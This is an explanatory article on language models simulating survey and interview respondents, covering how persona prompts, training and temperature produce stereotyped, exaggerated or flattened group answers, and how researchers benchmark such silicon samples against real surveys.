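# Stereotypes in Language-Model Simulations of Survey Respondents and Interview Subjects

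## Simulated respondents and what counts as a stereotype in their answers

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey or interview questions as if it were a person described to it. The description, which researchers call a persona, may give an age, a race, a level of schooling, a party or a sexuality. A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents whose personas together resemble a human sample. Political scientists introduced the idea in 2022, using a model that is now long out of date. By 2026, polling firms, market researchers and political campaigns had started using it.

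A model asked to play a lesbian, a farmer or a Black Republican may answer with the popular idea of such a person instead of what such people think. Testing for this takes care because the word "stereotype" covers several different faults, and researchers often ask models about groups without having them simulate anyone.

### How a language model takes a survey

A language model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. It writes by drawing one of the likelier pieces, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Earlier text changes these probabilities, which is how a persona works. For example, the name Trump is far more probable after "I'm a lifelong Republican, and in 2016 I voted for" than after the same sentence about a lifelong Democrat.

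A short prompt might tell the model that it is 2026 and that it is a 34-year-old married lesbian in Ohio with a bachelor's degree, who leans Democratic and follows politics now and then. The prompt might then ask how satisfied she is with the health care she can get near home, and instruct the model to reply with only one of four options: very, fairly, not very or not at all.

The researcher records the reply, swaps in the next persona and runs the prompt again. In *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, the machine-learning researcher Tewari explains that a pollster who wants 10,000 answers would vary the demographics and also rely on the model's built-in randomness, which yields different replies to the same prompt on different runs. Some researchers skip the repeated runs and look directly at the probability the model assigns to each answer. If the model gives "fairly satisfied"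 a probability of 0.7, about 70 percent of a long series of runs would produce that answer.

Running the model more times gives a more precise estimate of how likely it is to give each answer, but adds no information about people. The small margin of error of a human sample of 10,000 therefore does not apply to a silicon sample of the same size.

### Estimating a group and predicting a person

Researchers use simulated respondents to estimate how a group's answers are distributed and to predict what one particular person would answer. For the second use, they usually build a digital twin, a simulated respondent based on that person's earlier answers or interview. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes the twin's purpose as mimicking a single individual's specific behavior.

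A simulation can reproduce a group's distribution of answers without predicting individual answers well, and the reverse is also true. Suppose that 60 of 100 real nurses favor a longer shift and 40 oppose it, and that the model has no information that distinguishes one nurse from another. A silicon sample with 60 in favor and 40 against matches the group exactly, but if those answers are assigned to the nurses at random, it will match only about 52 of the 100 individuals (60 percent of the 60 plus 40 percent of the 40). A model that answered "in favor" for every nurse would match 60 individuals but leave out the opposing view held by the other 40.

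Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that most evaluations have looked only at the overall distribution of answers. They tested the harder task of predicting each person's answers, using a survey that followed Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three models five demographic facts about each respondent, the person's answers to 28 questions and the overall spread of answers in the population, then had the models predict that person's answers to 14 other questions. Even with this fairly full record of a person's opinions, the best model was exactly right 52.1 percent of the time, a modest gain over the 46.6 percent achieved by guessing the most common answer for everybody.

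### Where the practice came from

The term "silicon sampling" comes from *Out of One, Many*, a 2022 paper by Argyle, Busby and colleagues that was published in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that GPT-3 had many biases, rather than the single fixed lean that critics at the time tended to assume, and that a first-person backstory could bring out the biases of a particular kind of person. They looked for what they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real human subgroups.

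Their method rests on a small piece of probability. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The overall vote is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

GPT-3's own distribution of backstories, P(B), reflects the people who wrote its training text and matches the electorate poorly. Argyle and colleagues therefore took their backstories from real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and used GPT-3 only to estimate P(V | B), the probability of a vote given the backstory. This corrects the mix of people in the sample but not any error in how the model predicts a given kind of person will vote, which is where a stereotype would appear.

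"Out of One, Many" compared GPT-3's simulated votes with those participants reported for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. GPT-3 put the Republican share at 39.1, 43.2 and 47.2 percent, compared with 40.4, 47.7 and 41.2 percent among the real respondents. The correlation between individuals' simulated and reported votes ranged from 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect. GPT-3 could not have memorized the 2020 result, because its training text ended in 2019. The match was poor for people who leaned toward neither party, which suggests that much of the accuracy elsewhere came from the backstories. These stated each person's party and ideology, which largely predict how Americans vote.

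In another study, more directly about stereotypes, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 thousands of personas and had it list four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans under each one, as real people had done in an earlier survey. They hired 2,873 people to judge the lists blind. The judges thought that people had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5 percent of the human lists and 52.2 percent of GPT-3's, compared with 33 percent by chance.

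On the second measure, Argyle and colleagues counted it in a model's favor if readers could infer the persona from the answer. Answers based on a crude stereotype of a Republican would easily pass this test, probably more easily than a real Republican's answers would. GPT-3's lists were less revealing than the human ones, so exaggeration was not the problem here. Still, a high score alone is not enough to tell whether a model's answers are faithful or exaggerated.

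In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) reran classic experiments on language models. They created simulated participants by changing only a surname and a title such as Mr, Ms or Mx. In the first three of their four experiments, larger models came closer to the human findings.

This earlier work showed that a persona can steer a model's answers in roughly the right direction on American party politics. It left open how well the method would work with other models, on other subjects, and for groups whose opinions don't follow from their party.

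### Who uses simulated respondents in 2026, and why

Human surveys have become hard to carry out. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of humans, reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Tewari notes that one provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for the model's work on the word lists. Simulated answers also come back fast, so a client can try ten versions of a question in a morning.

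The third attraction is access to people whom pollsters seldom reach. A group that makes up 1 percent of adults will supply about ten people to a random sample of 1,000, too few to support findings about the group. Simulating a member of that group costs no more than simulating any other respondent. The case for simulation therefore seems strongest for such groups, but errors are also hardest to catch there because little human data exists for checking the results.

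Gallup, the polling company, is among the more cautious users. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe its partnership with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers. Starting in fall 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel sat for in-depth interviews, and Simile uses each person's interview and survey answers to create a digital twin. Gallup rules out using simulated answers for its published population estimates. It lists hard-to-reach populations among the possible uses, but its encouraging early results are for the general population, and it still plans to check accuracy across demographic subgroups.

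Others have adopted simulated respondents faster. In explaining why it does not collect "synthetic polls", 50+1 (2026) reported that Simile had raised $100 million in February and that the survey company Qualtrics had begun letting clients combine simulated and human panels on one platform. The New Statesman (2026), discussing silicon sampling, recounted that the news site Axios had cited a figure in March on how many people trust their doctors and nurses, and that the figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up. Political campaigns are also a market for simulated respondents. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed a researcher who had drawn up rules for when a political party may rely on a simulated focus group.

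Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, writes that the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organization, surveys real people and does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew did test simulated respondents, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reported that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with errors especially likely for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

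Pew Research Center also warns of bad actors who use AI to fake answers in surveys meant for humans. This fraud contaminates a human sample, unlike open simulation, which uses an honestly labeled silicon sample with no humans in it.

### What counts as a stereotype

A stereotype is ordinarily a fixed idea of what the members of a group are like, but simulated respondents need a narrower definition. Their answers are stereotyped when naming a group in the persona pushes them toward a common idea of that group in a way that real members' answers do not support. The comparison is with a human benchmark, meaning real people's answers to the same questions.

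A stereotype can be flattering, like the gay man who always has an eye for design. An unflattering answer is not a stereotype if real members of the group give it as often as simulated ones do.

A stereotype can also get the direction of a group difference right but exaggerate its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of lesbians and 50 percent of straight women support some policy, and that a silicon sample returns 98 and 45 percent. Anyone who checked only which group was more supportive would find nothing wrong. But the sample has widened the gap from 20 points to 53, and a campaign that trusted it would plan as if almost all lesbians supported the policy, when three in ten do not.

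Studies of bias in language models often run together three requests that call for different benchmarks.

| Request | Example | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own description of a group | What are bisexual men like? | Facts about bisexual men, where good data exist |
| The model's account of what society thinks of the group | What do most Americans think bisexual men are like? | A survey of the general public |
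| The model's answer as a member | You are a bisexual man of 45. How well do you get on with your neighbors? | A survey of bisexual men |

Only the third request calls for simulation. A correct answer to the second should be full of stereotypes, because the question is what people believe. A model might answer the first with a polite line about everyone being different and still portray a stereotyped character in response to the third, which asks about neighbors and doesn't hint at a test of prejudice. A model's answers to one kind of request are therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to the others.

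In Argyle and colleagues' study, simulated members of one party described the other. Real Republicans hold stereotypes of Democrats, and the reverse, so a simulated Republican who expresses them may be accurate. A simulation is at fault if it stereotypes the person who is speaking, but it should reproduce what that person believes about others, including any stereotypes.

A simulated portrait of a group can be wrong in four ways. Exaggeration means that simulated groups differ from each other more than the real groups do. For example, every simulated English respondent might drink tea and every American one coffee. Flattening means that simulated members of one group differ from each other less than real members do, as when all simulated grandfathers like to fish. Misportrayal means that simulated members of a group sound more like outsiders describing it than like its members. A simulated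 blind respondent might dwell on darkness, for instance, where a real one would complain about the bus. Caricature means that an answer overplays the traits tied to the named identity, whatever the question, as when a simulated vegan mentions tofu while giving directions to the station.

Exaggeration, lost variety, misportrayal and caricature can each occur without the others. For example, real 70-year-olds might average 6 on a ten-point scale and real 30-year-olds 4, with wide variation in both groups. A simulated sample in which every 70-year-old answers 6 and every 30-year-old answers 4 doesn't exaggerate the gap between the groups, but it loses all the variation within them. Researchers can measure both of these faults from multiple-choice answers. Misportrayal and caricature are easiest to see in free text, where a model that learned about a group partly from what outsiders wrote can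 sound like those outsiders.

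## Choosing what the model is told about each respondent

Anyone building a silicon sample has to decide what to put in each persona. The persona can be a line of demographics, a life story that a model made up, a real person's answers to earlier surveys, or the transcript of an interview with that person. The model uses its training to fill in whatever the persona leaves out, and many stereotypes enter that way.

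### Why naming a group brings out a stereotype

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) notes that the internet text models learn from seldom includes demographic facts about the people who wrote it. A lesbian who reviews a vacuum cleaner has no reason to mention her sexuality, so a model learns nothing about lesbians from her review. The word "lesbian" appears mostly where sexuality is the topic, in news stories, memoirs, jokes and political arguments, and much of that material was written by people who aren't lesbians. Putting the word in a persona pulls the model's answers toward that kind of text, even when the question is about vacuum cleaners.

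Training also rewards prediction, and the safest prediction about a stranger is what people of that description usually say. Minority views can still appear if the researcher draws answers in proportion to the model's probabilities. But researchers often lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors likely answers. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) used a temperature of 0.3, which turns a 70-30 split into roughly 94-6. At temperatures near zero, simulated respondents with the same persona all give the same answer.

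A persona that lists only demographics makes this worse. Two 34-year-old lesbians in Ohio with the same schooling and party may disagree about nearly everything, but their simulated counterparts have identical personas and therefore identical probabilities for every answer. Apart from chance, respondents in this kind of silicon sample can differ only if their demographic labels differ.

After the first stage of training, on raw text, developers show the model examples of instructions with good replies, including polite refusals of offensive requests, and adjust it toward the replies that human raters prefer. Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared six open models before and after this second stage, which they call alignment. Earlier computer-science research that they review had found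 that alignment makes a model's probabilities less faithful to the text it learned from and its answers less varied, but makes it better at taking on an assigned role. In one study they cite, GPT-4's refusals of sensitive questions varied with the demographic details in the prompt, and even with the sports team the persona supported.

In Lyman and colleagues' tests, neither the unaligned nor the aligned model was better for every purpose. An unaligned model may reproduce prejudice from the internet and wander off the task, while an aligned one follows the instructions but may avoid unflattering answers that many real people would give. Simulated respondents can therefore be inaccurate because they express too much prejudice or too little.

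*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of lost variety. The study tested five open models trained to follow instructions on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. In 88 percent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B put a probability above 0.999 on a single answer. It was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but its distributions of answers were further from the human ones than random answering. The study did not include the unaligned version of Llama, so it can't show how much of this came from the second stage of training.

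### A line of demographics

A demographic line takes almost no effort to write and can be used for people nobody has interviewed, but it can add very little accuracy. Taday Morocho and colleagues had two small open models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, on behalf of about 2,300 Americans. Each model answered once with up to eight facts about the person and once with none. The facts raised one model's rate of exact matches with the person's real answers from 39.1 to 39.8 percent and lowered the other's from 37.0 to 36.6 percent. Random guessing would have scored 27.3 percent.

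Party has a larger effect on simulated answers, at least on questions of American policy. In an unfinished draft, Shor and colleagues simulated answers to 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, for more than 17,000 of its respondents. (The number of models is 18 in the abstract but about 30 in the tables.) The best models got 72 percent of individual answers right, making about a third fewer errors than always guessing the majority view would. To see which characteristics influenced the answers, Shor and colleagues fitted the same regression to the real and simulated answers and compared the weights on each characteristic. They concluded that the models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes on every issue, and found much less evidence that the models accurately used anything else about the person.

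A sample like that can look more accurate as a whole than it is in any of its parts. The draft breaks down the errors by group for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. On the average issue, simulated support differed from real support by 10 points in the full sample, 18 points among Democrats and 30 points among Republicans. The full-sample error was smaller only because errors in the different parties ran in opposite directions and partly canceled.

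The draft singles out Black Republicans as a group that models simulate badly, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly predicted which side had majority support among Black Republicans on only half of the 30 issues, no better than chance, compared with 80 percent for all Republicans. However, its average error for Black Republicans was 27 points, slightly smaller than for Republicans in general. The survey had only 121 Black Republicans, so the human percentages could be off by about nine points. The model simulated Republicans of any race poorly.

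### A backstory written by a model

The obvious way to fill out a thin persona is to ask a model to add details. From a single census record, it might describe a nurse who has two sons and a bad knee and sings in a church choir. This makes the sample look more varied with little effort.

To test this, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six open models. They started from census data on traits such as age, sex, race and state, and let a model add more at each step. The model first chose facts such as income and occupation from fixed lists, then added tastes and political affiliation in its own words, and finally wrote a free-form description. The more of the persona a model had written, the further the simulated results drifted from real ones. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as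 them, the Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 presidential election by the last step. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 drifted the same way, although those results were presumably in the models' training data.

Longer descriptions also shifted answers to questions that weren't about elections. Simulated respondents became more likely to prefer an expensive green car to a cheaper one that was worse for the environment, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to those questions, so they could show the direction of the change but not the size of the error. A likely reason for the shift is that the descriptions were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and contained almost nothing about hardship. Prompting the model to be neutral made no substantial difference.

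This kind of persona is the riskiest for a study of stereotypes, because the added detail comes from the same training that produced the stereotype. A hundred simulated gay men might have different jobs and hometowns but all be proud, warm and active in their communities. Guidelines on silicon samples in NIM's *Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* raise the related objection that the researcher chooses any variety that comes from prompting, so it leaves out the unforeseen effects that would turn up in a human sample.

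### Earlier answers and interviews

The alternative is to get the detail from a real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, compared several ways of doing so on the same 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer, which followed a script about their life and views and improvised follow-up questions. Participants then took surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated the test questions two weeks later. The 2026 revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. In its main test, the model predicts each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without being given the person's answer to the question it is predicting.

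| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often cite the 2024 version of this study for the finding that interview-based twins predicted participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants repeated them. In the revision the figure is 87 percent (69.4 divided by 79.5). Giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75 percent on this scale, so it is fairer to measure how much of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency each method closed. The interview closed half of the gap, and the interview plus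 survey answers closed two thirds. Demographics closed about a twentieth, even with a strong recent model.

Richer personas also made the sample as a whole more lifelike. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions known from earlier research. One of them, ideological sorting, is close to a political stereotype because simulated people's attitudes match their ideology more tightly than real people's do. Compared with demographic personas, personas that combined interview and survey answers removed 60 percent of the excess sorting and 57 percent of the shortfall in variety. They did not reduce hyper-rationality, the tendency of simulated players to choose the most profitable option in economic games more often than people do.

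*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less encouraging result. The study used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking and economic preferences. An earlier test had found digital twins built from this dataset to be 88 percent as accurate as people's own retests, but had not compared them with simpler personas. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects ranging from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and put the same questions to their twins.

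Each simulated respondent, or twin, was scored by how close its answers came to the person's own. On a seven-point scale, a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. Twins given the person's full record, including 500 answers, averaged 0.748. Those given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference well within chance, and a prompt with no personal information averaged 0.734. The 500 answers helped more with telling people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20 with the full record and 0.145 with demographics. The average of all the twins' answers estimated the human average about as well as asking ten real people would.

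Peng and colleagues then identified five distortions. The twins were too little like individuals, relied on demographic stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases, and behaved too rationally. The reliance on stereotypes is surprising because each twin is given hundreds of facts about a real person, yet may still answer mostly according to that person's demographics.

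The two studies used different measures, and probably models of different strength, but I think they disagree mainly because the background information they gave the model differed in how relevant it was to the questions. A two-hour conversation about family, politics and run-ins with the police is directly relevant to the General Social Survey, and a respondent's other answers to that survey are even more relevant.

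A personality test score has much less to do with someone's view of hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues' results on economic games fit this explanation, since neither interviews nor survey answers improved predictions for those games.

Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, tested relevance more directly. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's movie reviews, shopping histories or answers to unrelated surveys, and then simulated how demographic groups would answer five surveys. These personas rarely beat a prompt with a single fact, such as "You are male". On the General Social Survey, 15.1 percent of the answers from the single-fact prompt would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 16.3 percent for shopping-based personas and 16.9 percent for review-based ones. Personas did better when they drew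 on the respondents' demographics and their answers to 80 percent of the same survey's questions. In three trials on the remaining questions, the mismatch fell from 13.1 to 11.1 percent, from 14.7 to 13.9 and from 16.9 to 15.3.

Real self-reports therefore help moderately when they cover the subject of the study. But each twin requires a living person who has agreed to answer questions, which limits the use of twins for studying small minorities. For example, a researcher who can't find 200 transgender men to survey can't build 200 twins of them either.

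### Whether richer personas help every group

Average accuracy could improve while the gaps between groups stay as wide as before or grow. The best sign that this need not happen is a result from Lee and colleagues, who sorted groups by how many respondents each had in the General Social Survey. Personas based on answers to the same survey beat the single-fact prompt for small, medium and large groups, and by the widest margin for small ones. But the 11 traits used to define the groups did not include sexuality. Each group also shared only one trait, such as an age bracket or a religion, so the result doesn't show whether the same holds for combinations like Black Republicans.

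Adding more demographic facts doesn't have this effect. In Taday Morocho and colleagues' test, accuracy rose for some groups and fell for others, and the largest changes tended to occur in the smallest groups. Some of that is noise, because a score based on 15 people is unstable. But a researcher studying one small group still couldn't know beforehand whether a longer persona would help or hurt. Even the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study, with over 500 answers each, represented some groups better than others.

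### How far results move when nothing of substance changes

A model's estimates of public opinion can vary with the order in which the prompt lists facts about each respondent. Shor and colleagues took 200 respondents and presented the same facts about them to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 100 random orders. On 13 of the 30 issues, the highest and lowest estimates of support were at least 10 percentage points apart. For a policy allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life, estimated support ranged from 21 to 41 percent.

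Those are the extremes of 100 tries. The typical deviation from the average was about two points, and newer models may vary less. But most studies use only one order, so the researchers can't tell whether their result is close to the average or at an extreme.

Wording can matter more than order. Lutz and colleagues compared nine ways of introducing a persona, including a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person one ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and a short interview in which the person states their gender and race. They also tried signaling identity through a surname. When they asked in English for self-descriptions, the third-person instruction led OLMo-2-32B to write 98.8 percent of its Hispanic personas' replies in another language. When the same identity terms appeared in interview form, it wrote none of them in another language. Across all five models, the interview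 form reduced the number of words that set minority personas apart from white and male ones, and made that number more equal between groups. On other measures, it narrowed the gaps between groups consistently only for the two OLMo models. It also brought survey answers somewhat closer to real ones in the best-performing model, which was one of the smallest.

Using a bigger model therefore doesn't remove the need to test the prompt, and neither does getting the same result twice. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran a survey about plant-based meat three weeks in a row, with human samples and with 21 silicon samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary on their research center's blog, reports how often results held up from one week to the next. The pass rate was 0.87 for the human samples. For the silicon samples, it was 0.59 when a single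 prompt produced them in bulk, 0.75 when the model built respondents one after another, and 0.86 when it first wrote a diverse set of personas and then expanded them into a larger sample.

By that standard, the best silicon samples were as dependable as people. But their agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 under nearly every condition, and the better procedures improved it much less than they improved repeatability. Stereotyped answers would easily pass a test of repeatability, because a model with a fixed picture of vegans will simulate them the same way each time.

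### Settings to fix in advance and settings to vary

With this many choices open, a researcher who tries enough prompts will probably find one that gives the hoped-for answer. The protection is to write the choices down before the first run:

- the exact model and version, and whether it has had preference training
- the temperature, and the number of runs per persona
- the source of the personas, the facts in them and their full wording
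- how an answer is read: from one reply, from the model's probabilities, or by asking for a whole distribution
- what happens to refusals and unusable replies, counted separately for each group

Researchers should then vary some settings on purpose. They can randomize the order of the persona's facts and of the answer options for each respondent, then do a few complete reruns in fixed orders to see how far the totals move. Repeating one of those reruns unchanged shows how much of the movement is ordinary randomness. They should also test at least one other wording of the persona and one other model.

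The most informative way to vary the prompt is to remove information from it. Taday Morocho and colleagues recommend always reporting results from the same prompt with no persona, which shows whether the persona improved anything. For a study of stereotypes, a second version should remove only the identity in question from the persona. If a simulated bisexual woman's answers about her commute change when the word "bisexual" is removed, the label is affecting them, and only real bisexual women's answers can show whether it should. A third version should drop party and ideology, because if the model relies on them, a stereotype of Democrats may be mistaken for a finding about bisexual women.

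Each version of the prompt gives its own estimate of the difference between groups, and the study should report the full range. If simulated bisexual and straight women differ by 12 points in the main version and by 2 to 20 points in the others, the prompt affects the result as much as the group does.

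## Comparing simulated answers with a real sample

Rerunning a simulation with different prompts shows how much its answers depend on the prompt. To learn whether any of those answers are right, a researcher has to ask real people the same questions and use their answers as the benchmark. A poor benchmark can hide stereotypes in a simulation or make an accurate simulation look stereotyped.

### Setting up the comparison

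Real and simulated respondents should get the same questions, word for word, with the same answer options. If people could choose "don't know" and the model couldn't, the simulated sample will look more opinionated for that reason alone. The dates should match as well, because opinion of a president can shift several points in a few months, and a model's training text ends some time before a new survey begins.

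The best benchmark is a probability sample, in which the researcher picks people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as home addresses. An opt-in sample is cheaper and consists of people who volunteered, usually by joining a website that pays them to take surveys.

The number of people in each group limits what the comparison can detect. The margin of error for a percentage is roughly 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. For an evenly split group of 100, that is 10 points either way, and for the gap between two such groups it is about 14 points. Suppose lesbians and straight women differ by 12 points in a survey with 100 of each, and by 24 points in the simulation. The survey can't show that the model exaggerated the gap, because 24 is within the margin of error. An ordinary national sample contains too few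 members of sexual minorities to reach even this level of precision.

The model's training text may also include the survey results, since news articles and polling sites publish the answers to standard questions. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* argues that a test on past results can't show whether a model predicted the answers or memorized them. Verasight reported earlier in the year that its own digital twins came within 2.1 points of the human figure on approval of Donald Trump, which pollsters ask about constantly, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer questions. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) had researchers submit new questions, which they put to 2,000 adults and a matched silicon sample. The simulation failed to reproduce the human pattern on either political or non-political questions.

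New questions are therefore the safest choice. If those aren't available, a researcher can use unpublished results. Either way, the researcher should save the simulated answers before seeing the human answers, and turn off web search so the model can't look up the human answers.

Finally, researchers have to compare more than the topline, which is the result for the whole sample. In a study of 1,500 adults, Verasight checked the topline, the subgroups, the match between each person and their simulated counterpart, and the answers to questions missing from the model's training data. An accurate topline can hide inaccurate subgroup results, as it partly did in Shor and colleagues' simulation. Verasight's later digital twins were off by 6.6 points on the topline and by 10 to 14 points within party groups.

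### Why a score needs a simple baseline

If 90 percent of people agree with a statement, a program that always answers "agree" will be right for 90 percent of them without using any information about them. A language model that gets 85 percent right is less accurate than this program, even though 85 percent sounds high.

A simple baseline is a prediction of this kind, made without AI. One way to use it is to calculate

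skill = 1 − (the model's error ÷ the baseline's error).

If the baseline is wrong about 10 people in 100, a model that is wrong about 8 has a skill of 0.2, and one that is wrong about 15 has a skill of −0.5. A skill of zero means the model is as accurate as the baseline.

The natural baseline for a study of stereotypes is the survey average, applied to every group. Suppose 61 percent of all women support a policy, including 70 percent of lesbians and 60 percent of straight women. Using the average for both groups gives errors of 9 and 1 points. A model that estimates 90 percent for lesbians and 58 percent for straight women ranks the two groups correctly, but its errors are 20 and 2 points, so it is less accurate for both groups than an estimate that ignores sexuality.

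Other baselines test other abilities.

| Simple baseline | What the researcher needs | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for every person | The topline | The model can tell some individuals apart |
| The survey average, for every group | The topline | The model's group differences are better than assuming none |
| The usual answer of real people with the same demographics | A human sample with enough people in each group | The model adds something to what demographics already predict |
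| Artificial answers that copy the statistical patterns of other people's answers | A full set of individual human answers | The model captures how opinions go together better than existing human data do |

All of these baselines use human data, which a researcher studying a new question or an unsurveyed group won't have. That researcher may therefore have no better alternative in practice, even to a model that loses to a baseline in a test. But such a model's simulation of the group is still unreliable, which is a bigger problem when there is no data to check it against.

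A simulation's score should also be judged against the highest score it could reasonably be expected to reach, because even a second sample of real people wouldn't match the first exactly. Park and colleagues set this limit by asking the same people the same questions again. Researchers who can't do that can split the human sample in two and compare the halves.

### Surveys of the general public

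In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had a ChatGPT model, now long obsolete, answer as participants in the American National Election Studies. The simulated averages were close to the real ones, but a researcher who checked only the averages would have missed three problems. The simulated answers varied far less than the human ones, as Verasight recounts, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. The relationships between people's characteristics and their answers also differed from the real relationships.

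Newer models and richer personas have not removed the problem. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew report published on September 30, 2026, compared digital twins with Pew's own high-quality polls and found the twins especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. These two faults can easily occur together. If every simulated Democrat gives one answer and every simulated Republican gives another, the gap between the parties is too wide and the disagreement within each party disappears. When both parties lean the same way, the same uniformity makes a majority look nearly unanimous.

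*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared simulated answers with ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada, which covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Three leading models answered as groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group.

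The overall average is harder to beat as a baseline than it sounds, because on many questions real groups differ by only a few points and the average is already a good estimate for each of them. Stereotypes do harm on these questions because the model produces a clear difference between groups where there is almost none.

Ratto also found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models rarely identified which groups differed most, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. On some questions, they erased real differences in daily life, such as access to services. A government agency using simulated answers to find out who can't see a doctor might wrongly conclude that access is about equal across groups.

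Studies disagree on whether models make groups look too different or too similar. Pew found that models mostly exaggerated differences, and Ratto found that the direction of the error changed with the topic. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which tested how much of a survey panelist's record a model needs, found that models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in circumstances but shrank or even reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin.

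That last result seems to conflict with Ratto's, in which differences in circumstances were among those that disappeared. This may be because "circumstances" covers very different things. A model can guess from someone's age and income whether they own a home, but not whether they can get a clinic appointment, which depends on where they live and what has happened to them. Until someone tests this, a researcher can't assume that a model errs in the same direction on a new topic as on an old one. *Necessary for What?* proposes that survey organizations audit a model on questions they have already asked, then decide which estimates may draw on people's records.

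### Predicting which products people like

Some of the best evidence for simulation comes from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) simulated 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products. In the original surveys, 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a product. The researchers work at PyMC Labs, a consulting firm, and at Colgate-Palmolive, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

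Maier and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each product idea and had them answer as people with given demographics. When asked for a number on a five-point scale, the models nearly always replied 3, while most real people had chosen 4 or 5. The researchers then asked for a short written reply instead. A separate program turned the reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. A reply such as "I'd probably buy it" might count mostly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

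With this method, GPT-4o reached what the abstract calls 90 percent of human test–retest reliability. This doesn't mean that 90 percent of the answers were correct. Maier and colleagues averaged the ratings for each product and calculated the correlation between the real and simulated averages across the 57 products. Then they split the human respondents to each survey in half, 2,000 times over, to see how well one half's averages correlated with the other's. The score is

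(correlation of simulated with human averages) ÷ (correlation of human with human averages).

If the human halves correlated at 0.70, for example, and the simulation at 0.63, the score would be 90 percent.

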